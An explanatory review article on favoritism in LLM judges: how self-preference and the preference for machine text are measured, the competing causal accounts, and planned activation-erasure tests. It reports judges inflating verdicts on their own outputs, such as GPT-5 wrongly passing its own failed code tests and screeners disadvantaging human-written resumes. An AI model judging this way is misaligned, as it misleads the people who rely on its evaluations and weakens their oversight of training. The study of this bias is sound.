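# Does erasing an authorship concept from a model's activations remove its favoritism as a judge?

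## Background: AI judges, authorship and concepts inside a model

Developers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) as judges, which score a text or choose the better of two. These judges often favor machine-written text over text by people, and some appear to favor their own text most of all. As a judge processes a text, it computes internal activations. Researchers can often tell from these activations whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and they can edit the activations as the model runs. If the favoritism depends on this authorship information, erasing it should change the verdicts. If the favoritism comes from features of style and content that affect the verdict some other way, the judge should still favor machine text after the erasure.

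### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the text to be judged, the criteria and a request for a verdict. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the possible replies as a numerical score, a label, a ranking, a choice between candidates or a written rationale. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the standard it applies comes from its training and the prompt. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had judges compare two news summaries and answer only "1" or "2". They used the probability the model gave each answer to measure how strongly it preferred one summary over the other.

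A reward model does similar work but has a different output stage. An ordinary language model turns its last hidden state, the vector of numbers it has computed by the end of the text, into probabilities for the next word, while a reward model turns that vector into a quality score. Developers train it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to score the preferred response higher. Some production models output several scores, according to *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models. Usually there is only one score, which *BiasReducer* (2026) describes as a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant. Because this readout is linear, one can calculate how much any component of the final vector adds to the score.

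The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to give responses that score well. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also mentions best-of-N sampling (generating several responses and keeping the top-scoring one), filtering training data, and automated red-teaming, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. LLM judges rank models on benchmarks. Outside research, they grade student essays, screen job applications and review code (Haverals and Martin, *The human-authorship halo*, 2025).

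### Why favoritism matters

Favoritism is the part of a judge's preference that comes from a text's source rather than its quality. Self-preference is favoritism toward text the judge itself wrote. Machine-over-human preference is favoritism toward text written by any language model over text written by people.

On a benchmark, favoritism inflates the rating of whichever model most resembles the judge. Panickssery and colleagues point out that in training, a reward model that scores similar models higher provides weaker oversight of them, and that the bias can grow when a model learns from its own feedback. Favoritism also makes scores less informative. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected blind ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. Human readers saw no significant difference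 between the two groups on nine of eleven dimensions, while the LLM judge gave every machine story full marks on six, so its scores on those six could not be used to distinguish one machine story from another.

When AI judges screen people, applicants who didn't write with the favored model are at a disadvantage. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written resumes. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, call the price of access to a leading model under such conditions a "gate tax" on taking part in the economy.

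A judge that prefers machine text isn't necessarily biased, since the machine text may be better. Laurito and colleagues therefore call a preference bias only where LLMs choose the machine-written version more often than people do. For product descriptions, LLMs chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time and people chose it 36% of the time, though the study's entire human sample was 13 research assistants. Self-preference is even harder to establish. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the self-preference measured in earlier studies came from judges' uncertainty about hard cases.

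### A biased verdict

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, a news report and two one-sentence summaries of it. The report covered a decision by Alex Salmond, then Scotland's first minister, to set up a judge-led inquiry into the £776 million Edinburgh trams project, which had run far over budget and schedule. Llama had written the first summary, which the prompt labelled "your response". It opened with Salmond's announcement and dated the project's start to 2003. GPT-3.5 had written the second, which was labelled "other model's response" and opened with the trams starting to run. Llama chose its own summary, but a panel of three models from other developers had preferred GPT-3.5's by majority, so the researchers class Llama's choice as illegitimate self-preference.

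It is debatable how bad the verdict was. Llama's summary includes the year 2003, which appears nowhere in the article as printed in the paper. But the GPT-3.5 summary describes the start of the tram service as "prompting" the inquiry, and the article does not support that either. Other verdicts are also hard to assess. Human annotators who checked the panel's decisions agreed with 80.2% of them overall, but with only 43.8% in the cases that the panel's vote had marked as biased.

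### Three authorship concepts

Language models wrote both tram summaries, so a general preference for machine-written text cannot explain Llama's choice. Llama may have picked its own summary because the wording matched its style, or because the prompt identified that summary as its own. Studies of favoritism often don't separate these possibilities, and an experimenter who wants to erase "authorship" from a model has to decide which concept to erase.

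Whether a machine wrote a text doesn't depend on who judges it, so a judge that responds to machine authorship will favor other models' prose as readily as its own. This seems to have happened in the study by Laurito and colleagues, where the same five models served as writers and judges and shared a preference for machine text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed those choices to see whether any judge liked its own prose more than the writer's general appeal and the judge's general leaning would predict. The reanalysis detected no such extra preference, and it had a good chance of detecting one of 3.4 percentage points or more.

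Whether "I wrote this" is true depends on who is judging. A summary by Llama is the judge's own text when Llama judges it, but not when GPT-4 does. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Panickssery and colleagues use the word "self" in a purely empirical sense, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself, and they stress that a model could prefer its own text without recognizing it. A model could also appear to recognize its own text without truly doing so. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) distinguish true self-recognition, which requires knowledge of one's own writing style, from noticing that two sets of texts differ or that one reads as less human. Their model could tell its own writing from other models' on three of four datasets. When they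 trimmed all texts to equal length, it lost most of that ability but could still tell its own writing from human writing. Much of what looks like self-recognition may therefore be recognition that a machine wrote the text.

A prompt can label a text as written by a particular author, and that label may be false. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, isolated the effect of such labels by removing prose style. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a common list of 200 ready-made sentences, and then scored the sets. The label "your own selection" raised scores and "another language model" lowered them, regardless of who had made the selection.

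Labels can also make judges less likely to choose machine text. Haverals and Martin had 13 models compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. Without labels, the judges chose the GPT-4 passage 49% of the time. With correct labels the figure fell to 30%, and with the labels swapped it rose to 64%. The judges thus penalized text labelled "AI-generated", although in other tasks judges favor unlabelled machine prose. A single internal "machine" quantity that always raises the score could not produce both results.

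### Reading and editing a concept

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of activations (4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B). Each layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. The running total is called the residual stream.

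A direction is a unit vector in the space of these activations. How far an activation vector extends along a direction is a single number, and for some concepts there is a direction where that number rises and falls with the concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that models generally encode high-level concepts this way. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites truth, sentiment and political ideology as examples from earlier work, and reports a direction for "machine-written" as well.

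Researchers find directions with probes, simple classifiers that they train to detect a concept in activations. They collect texts with and without the property, record the activations for each, and fit a boundary between the two groups. A cruder method uses the difference between the groups' average activations as the direction. A working probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

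Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behavior in a particular way. Ackerman and Panickssery steered Llama3-8b-Instruct with a vector for "I wrote this". They could make the model say it had written human-written texts by adding the vector, and deny writing its own texts by subtracting it. Concept erasure edits the activations so that a given class of classifier can no longer detect the concept in them. The simplest method removes each activation vector's component along the concept's direction.

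Steering shifts the activations for both texts in a comparison by the same amount, so the difference between the texts remains at that layer. It can show that a direction can influence a verdict. Erasure removes the difference, which tests whether the verdict depended on it.

### Two causal pictures

Suppose language models tend to write smooth, evenly structured sentences, and judges favor texts with such sentences. On one account, these sentences activate a representation of authorship inside the judge, and the representation influences the verdict. Panickssery and colleagues propose a version of this account for self-preference, in which models prefer their own outputs because they recognize them. On this account, smooth sentences earn favor only through the representation, so erasing it should remove the favoritism.

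On the other account, the smooth sentences affect the authorship representation and the verdict separately. A probe would still find the representation, and its strength would still correlate with the verdicts because both have the same cause. But erasing the representation would not change the verdicts, since they never depended on it. A preference for familiar text would fit this account. Chae and colleagues describe a proposal by Wataoka and colleagues that judges favor text of low perplexity, meaning text the model can easily predict, and a judge could do that without representing an author. Ackerman and Panickssery found that in Llama3-8b-Instruct, perplexity had little relation to whether the model labeled a text as its own. In that model, at least, a preference for familiar text would probably not depend on self-recognition.

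Most behavioral evidence fits both accounts. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to be better or worse at self-recognition and found that self-preference rose in line with it. They also said that this could not fully validate the causal claim. In their example, if a model uses verbosity as a cue to recognize its own text, training it to judge verbosity may raise both recognition and preference, but that alone does not make verbosity a rival explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference differed sharply between outputs that judges recognized as their own and outputs they did not. This result is also ambiguous, because a model's most typical outputs would be the easiest to recognize and, on the second account, also the ones its judge liked best.

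Swapping labels is a more direct intervention. When Panickssery and colleagues reversed the source labels on pairs of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences on one news dataset. There was no clear change on the other dataset or for Llama 2. A stated author can evidently change a judge's verdict, but this doesn't show that style affects verdicts through the same mechanism when no label is present.

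Both accounts can be partly true, with some features producing favoritism through the authorship representation and others producing it independently. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that the bias recovered when they neutralized stylistic differences more completely. They suggest that recognition and preference can operate on many semantic levels. If both accounts are partly true, erasing the authorship concept would reduce favoritism without ending it. The size of the reduction would measure how much of the favoritism depends on the authorship representation, but only if the erased direction encodes authorship. If the direction for "machine-written" mostly encodes smooth sentences, removing it would reduce favoritism under either account.

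## How favoritism is measured and how large it is

Most studies of self-preference show a judge pairs of texts, one of which the judge wrote, and record the probability with which it chooses each. Barzdukas and colleagues subtract one probability from the other and average the result over all n pairs:

bias = (1/n) × Σ [P(judge chooses its own text) − P(judge chooses the other text)]

The result lies between −1 and 1. A judge that chooses its own text half the time gets 0.

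This number mixes favoritism with quality. Suppose three judges each compare ten pairs and answer with complete certainty. Judge A wrote the better text in eight pairs and chooses its own text in those eight, so its bias is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although it makes no mistakes. Judge B wrote the better text in five pairs and chooses its own in those five and three more, so its bias is also 0.6. Judge C wrote the better text in two pairs and chooses its own in those two and three more, so its bias is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although it wrongly favors itself as often as judge B does.

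The same thing happens with real judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also rated its answers best overall. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing answers, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

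The order of the texts also distorts the measurement. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Researchers therefore run each comparison in both orders and either average the results or discard the pairs where the verdict changed. Averaging pulls the measured preference toward 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and prefers machine text in 90% of the remaining cases. Overall, it picks machine text only 58% of the time.

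### Gold judges

Separating favoritism from quality requires an independent judgment of which text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote of three LLMs that wrote neither text as its gold judgment. It measures self-preference as how often a judge chooses its own text minus how often the gold judgment favors that text. In one comparison between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, and Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The gold judgment favored Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated itself, even though it chose its own answers more often than Llama chose them.

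Gold judges should come from other model families, because judges also favor other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Żatuchin, 2026) found a same-family advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in four families of open-weight models, even though no judge scored its own output.

Barzdukas and colleagues apply gold judgments to individual pairs and distinguish three cases:

- In illegitimate self-preference, the judge chooses its own text and the gold judges prefer the other one.
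- In legitimate self-preference, the judge chooses its own text and the gold judges agree.
- In unbiased agreement, the judge and the gold judges both prefer the other model's text.

The scheme leaves out a fourth possibility, that the judge may reject its own text when the gold judges prefer it. These cases matter because a merely careless judge makes mistakes in both directions, so counting only the mistakes in its own favor makes carelessness look like favoritism.

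Gold judgments are also more reliable in aggregate than individually. Chen and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers by a large and a small Llama model. People preferred the large model's answer in 63% of pairs and the gold judges preferred it in 66%, but the two agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. As the tram example showed, agreement can be much lower in the cases that a panel marks as biased.

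Chen and colleagues also model verdicts with a simple equation, which shows that the measured size of favoritism depends on the choice of pairs. The judge chooses its own text with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality and b is the judge's bias toward its own text. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose its own text with probability σ(δ).

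A bias of b = 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73% when the two texts are equally good (δ = 0), but only from 95% to 98% when the judge's own text is far better (say, δ = 3). Favoritism is therefore easiest to detect in quality-matched pairs, meaning two texts from different sources that independent graders rate as equally good.

### Self-recognition and self-preference

Panickssery and colleagues first linked self-preference to self-recognition in April 2024, before gold judgments came into use. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. They then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which the model had written. All three recognized their own summaries more often than chance, GPT-4 with 73.5% accuracy.

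The researchers had no independent measure of quality, so they used a consistency check. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged only quality and agreed about it, their average probabilities of choosing their own summaries over the other's would add up to 1. The sum was higher for every pair of models, so each model in a pair rated its own summaries more highly than the other model rated them. The sum doesn't show which model was biased, and it would also exceed 1 if each model wrote in the style it rates highest.

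The fine-tuning test mentioned earlier used 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both reached over 90% accuracy, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. The two were also related within individual pairs, but less consistently. Before training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary correlated with its preference for that summary at 0.41 on XSUM (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement). Training on XSUM raised this correlation to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

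As a control, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated properties of the summaries, such as length, number of vowels and readability. Recognition and preference followed the same linear relationship in these models, which the researchers take as a sign that the fine-tuning procedure did not create the correlation. But it also means that recognition and preference moved together without training on recognition, as they would if both depended on the same features of the text.

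### Mistakes that look like self-preference

Illegitimate self-preference covers only cases where the judge's own text was worse, so every mistake the judge makes on them counts as favoring itself. A judge that chose at random would pick its own text in half of these cases.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026) corrects for this by changing the author of the losing text. Suppose a judge's answer to a math problem lost to a reference answer. The researchers look for a proxy, another model whose answer to the same problem also lost to the reference. The judge then compares each losing answer with the reference. If it votes for the proxy's answer as often as for its own, it is bad at judging this problem, whoever wrote the answer. The researchers count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

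The researchers reran earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. About half of the examples still showed a statistically significant effect, but only 10.4% of the total self-preference exceeded the proxy baseline. The results varied widely between judges and tasks:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own losing text | Left after subtracting the proxy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
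| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 (math problems) | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness | 37.6% | 9.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 points |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The XSUM rows come from the setting that Panickssery and colleagues studied. In these rows, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for the proxies' losing summaries more often than for their own. This result probably overstates the correction, because GPT-4's proxies included newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose summaries could lose to the reference and still be better than GPT-4's losing summaries. The researchers acknowledge that their matching cannot rule out such differences on a given item, although they found that judges and proxies had similar win rates overall.

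The correction also overturns a finding about model size. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models of various sizes judge their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a self-preference score of 41.7%, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored only 2.1%. They concluded that larger models are less biased. In the proxy test, which used the same opponent and the same set of instructions, the smallest model voted for its own losing answers 49.8% of the time, about the rate expected from random choice. It voted for other models' losing answers just as often, so subtracting that rate left no self-preference. The 14-billion-parameter model made fewer mistakes, but after the subtraction it still favored its own losing answers by 9.2 percentage points.

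Because the proxies are also language models, the baseline removes any general preference for machine-written text. The 10.4% therefore estimates how much favoritism depends on the text being the judge's own. Any preference for machine over human text has to be measured separately.

### Self-preference in newer judges

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers matched for quality. The models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three human experts grouped 1,000 deliberately difficult answers by quality and agreed with 79.8% of the score-based classifications.

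Yang and colleagues then measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias against itself of 22.9 points. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored those of others, and three were close to neutral.

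Seven of the 20 models failed a basic competence test, which required picking the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time. Of the 13 that passed, six favored themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavored themselves by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

Either answer in a pair by two other models can be the designated one, so the baseline is on average half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for judges swayed by the order of the answers. It can't remove a general preference for a style if the judge's own answers have more of that style than its competitors' answers, although Yang and colleagues say that it removes such preferences. So LongCat's 30.7 points could partly reflect a preference for features that its answers happen to have.

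Ansari and colleagues measure favoritism by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. They take the average rank the seven other judges gave an answer and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher in the list of eight than the other judges did. All eight models favored their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

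Each answer has seven competitors, so moving up one position in the ranking raises the share of competitors it beats by about 14 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answer above 89.5% of competitors, about 42 points more than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 favored its own answers by about 14 points, which was close to the maximum possible because the other judges already ranked them second on average, leaving only about one position to gain.

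Every judge saw the same answer, so differences in answer quality can't explain the favoritism, but differences in the judges' standards could. GPT-5.6 Sol may write the kind of medical answer that its own criteria reward, and so favor its own answers without using any representation of authorship. The physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known which judges were right about the medicine.

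These results differ on how common self-preference is, and even on its direction. Raw scores are no more consistent. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, the gap between a judge's average score for its own selections and for those of other models ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The apparent self-preference largely disappeared once they controlled for confounds such as the quality of the selections. An experimenter therefore has to measure whether a given judge favors itself on the task in question.

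### Machine text against human text

The evidence that models prefer machine-written text to human-written text is more consistent. Laurito and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. For products, the writing model saw only the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, it saw the full text without the abstract and was asked to write roughly as much as the original. The same five models then saw the two descriptions in both orders and chose which product, paper or film to recommend.

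Human research assistants made the same choice for the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The human rate estimates how much of the preference the machine text deserves:

| Machine text | Chosen by LLMs | Chosen by people | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 89% | 36% | 53 points |
| GPT-4, papers | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| GPT-4, films | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| GPT-3.5, products | 66% | 29% | 37 points |
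| GPT-3.5, papers | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| GPT-3.5, films | 56% | 57% | −1 point |

Only six people judged each kind of text, so the smaller differences are uncertain. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human ones, so the models' preference for these may have been largely deserved. But people and models disagreed about which product descriptions were better. Żatuchin's reanalysis found that each of the five models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

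Newer comparisons found similar results. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and an LLM judge compared literature reviews by people and by AI systems. The experts ranked the human reviews first, but the LLM judge gave them an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) of 310 for overall usefulness, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means GPT-5.2 would win practically every comparison with the human reviews. In the story experiment by Tutone and colleagues, the LLM judge's scores for human and machine stories differed significantly on all eleven dimensions, while human readers' scores differed significantly on two.

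A panel of LLMs is a poor gold standard for this kind of favoritism, because models from different families can share a preference for machine-written prose. A majority vote would then record that bias as quality. The comparison has to come from human judgments or from a check that doesn't depend on preference, such as whether a math answer is correct.

### What erasure should change

In an erasure experiment on machine-over-human preference, the target for the judges is the rate at which people choose the machine text. A target of 50% is right only when the paired texts are matched for quality. With GPT-4's paper abstracts, a successful erasure would lower the rate at which judges choose the machine abstract from 78% to about 61%. Lowering it to 50% would remove the favoritism but also make the judges underrate the machine abstracts.

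An intervention against self-preference should reduce how much more often the judge votes for its own losing text than for comparable losing text by other models. The judge should still choose its own text when it is better. A high flip rate, the share of verdicts that the intervention changes, is therefore good only among the illegitimate cases. Among the legitimate cases and the cases of unbiased agreement, it means the intervention has damaged the judge.

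The erasure test also requires a judge that favors itself. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the judge in the tram example, voted for its own losing answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points above the proxy baseline. If erasing "I wrote this" left those verdicts unchanged, that would not count against the authorship account, because there was almost no favoritism to remove.

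## What changing the text or its label shows

Researchers can look for the cause of favoritism by editing what the judge reads, without examining the model's internals. They can change only an answer's wording or only its stated author, and if the verdict changes, the judge was responding to whichever one they changed. Most such experiments concern self-preference.

### Swapping two words

Mahbub and Feng tested whether a judge that is less able to recognize its own answer also favors it less. They used QuALITY, a four-option reading test with passages of about 4,200 words. Five models each picked an option and wrote a short reason for it. The same models then judged pairs of these answers in which exactly one option was correct. Mahbub and Feng focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, so the judge could be right only by voting for the other answer. In a separate prompt, they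 asked the judge which answer it had written. Judges were more likely to vote for a wrong answer if they identified it as their own (r = 0.63).

A model outside the panel then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Self-recognition and self-preference both fell. Four further judges showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Identified its own answer | Voted against its own wrong answer |
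|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

The changes are small, and the recognition and accuracy columns don't match well. Mistral identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, yet it voted for its own wrong answer in 73% of cases. The synonyms lowered its recognition by about one point and raised its accuracy by almost seven, the largest gain in the table. Mistral's votes can't have depended much on its ability to identify its own answers.

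To check whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng had 30 annotators compare 500 answers before and after the edit. The annotators saw no difference in quality. The same edits also affected judges much less when the judges compared two other models' answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edits work mainly by reducing self-recognition.

But these checks don't rule out another explanation, that the judge favors predictable text. Mahbub and Feng took the idea for the edits from detectors of machine-written text. The detectors work because a small edit makes a text much less predictable to the model that wrote it, while the same edit to someone else's text has less effect. A judge that favors predictable text would therefore also react more strongly to edits in its own answers, whether or not it recognized them.

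Results on programming problems also suggest that a judge's recognition of its own work and its preference for that work can change independently. A separate model rewrote the judges' solutions in a different coding style, and the researchers kept only rewrites that produced the same output on every test. Overall, recognition fell and accuracy rose. But when Llama-3.3-70B judged its own faulty programs against correct ones by GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5% while its recognition stayed at about 14%. When Llama-3.1-70B judged its programs against GPT-4o's, its recognition fell from 25.6% to 17.1% and its accuracy did not change. The samples are small (the GPT-3.5 percentages are consistent with about 22 programs), so some of these differences between recognition and accuracy may be due to chance.

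### Paraphrasing the competitor

When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer while keeping the meaning, self-recognition and self-preference both rose. If judges favored their own style, giving both answers that style should have removed the advantage. The researchers attribute the rise to "shared belief", meaning that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge votes for the one it agrees with and also takes that one for its own.

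Shared belief can explain why self-preference survived the paraphrase. The two answers named different options, and the judge had already chosen the wrong one when it answered the question itself. When it read the passage again, it would probably make the same mistake and vote for any answer that also made it. This isn't favoritism toward a source, and the proxy baseline in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is meant to subtract this effect.

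The rise in self-preference is harder to explain. If the judge liked its own style, the paraphrase should have helped the competitor, even if shared belief outweighed that help. Perhaps the paraphrases lost some of the detail that had made the correct answers convincing. Mahbub and Feng report the human quality check for synonym swaps but not for paraphrases, so damage to the competitor's answer remains a possible cause.

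Another of their experiments set belief against wording by showing the judge its own chosen option with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when they themselves had written the reason for it. The weaker judges became more likely to choose their original wrong option when the competitor had written the reason. Belief therefore had not fully replaced wording as the cause, since judges would then have stayed with their own option. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of style, because a judge's own reason contains the arguments that the judge finds convincing.

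The paraphrase experiment shows a problem with treating self-recognition as the cause of self-preference. A judge may label an answer as its own because it agrees with the answer, and erasing the authorship concept would not remove that agreement.

### Favoring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favor text they find familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of n tokens,

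perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | everything before it))

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Models usually assign lower perplexity to their own text than to other text, so a judge that scores low-perplexity text higher would show self-preference.

Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference in eight judges using Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which people had compared two models' responses. GPT-4 showed the most self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one.

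They then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Most of the six open models they tested favored the more predictable response, and four did so more strongly than people. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own responses about as often as other models' responses. This is what one would expect if authorship had no effect beyond predictability.

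Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so this analysis omits the judge with the largest bias. Their example of GPT-4's bias also points to a cause other than perplexity. A user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own list, which began with a disclaimer that it could not see physical objects, while people preferred GPT-3.5's list, which had no disclaimer. The researchers suggest that advanced models may reward responses that follow the same policies as their own. The bias would then come from using the same standard to write and judge answers, which need not involve perplexity.

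*Who Judges Matters* found more support for the perplexity account in judges that never scored their own text. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own model family. Controlling for predictability reduced the statistical effect of shared family by 61%, but the remaining effect was significant. The researchers don't interpret the 61% as the share of the effect that predictability causes, because a common cause could make text both easier to predict and more highly rated. They measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each response.

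Other evidence suggests that predictability is at most part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges comparing answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and perplexity. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

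*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models at successive stages of training. Later training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed how much the model favored predictable writing as a judge. For a cleaner test, the researchers tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, using Zephyr, a small open model. Asking for less predictable stories didn't work, and more random sampling made the stories less predictable but also worse. Raters preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. Predictability and quality are evidently hard to separate, so the correlations found by Wataoka and colleagues could partly reflect quality that judges detect more readily than people do.

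### Comparing similar outputs

Another approach is to compare a judge's verdicts on its own outputs with its verdicts on other models' outputs that have similar properties. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* did this with judges that checked one criterion at a time, such as whether a program passes a particular test. It measured how often a judge wrongly marked failed criteria as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

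GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, but only 1.9% of the tests that other families' programs had failed, a ratio of about 20. GPT-5's programs may have contained subtler mistakes, so the researchers also compared it with one rival at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. The ratio was still about 5 to 12 against three strong rivals.

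They then calculated the ratio separately for outputs of different length and perplexity, and for outputs that the judge did or did not identify as its own. The rows on length cover twelve judges, and the others cover nine open-weight judges:

| Outputs compared | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (following instructions) | HealthBench (medical chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
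| Longest quarter | 5.32 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Lowest-perplexity quarter | 1.48 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Own outputs, recognized | 1.88 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| Own outputs, not recognized | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.78 |

The researchers see the perplexity results as evidence against Wataoka and colleagues' perplexity account, because some self-preference remained among the most predictable quarter of outputs. It clearly remained for code, but almost none remained on the other two benchmarks, which is compatible with that account. That quarter also covers a wide range of perplexity, and the judge's own outputs may have been the most predictable ones within it. The higher-perplexity quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable comparison.

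Recognition made a large difference for code and little for instructions. Even for code, the cause is uncertain, because the researchers split the judges' own outputs by whether the judge identified them as its own. A judge may be more likely to identify a program as its own if the program looks correct to it, and it would also be more likely to pass such a program no matter who wrote it.

Length had no consistent effect on self-preference. For code, self-preference increased with length, perhaps because longer programs are harder to check. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. But when the judges' own text was longer than usual, they favored it less if it was a single answer and more if it was a conversation with a patient.

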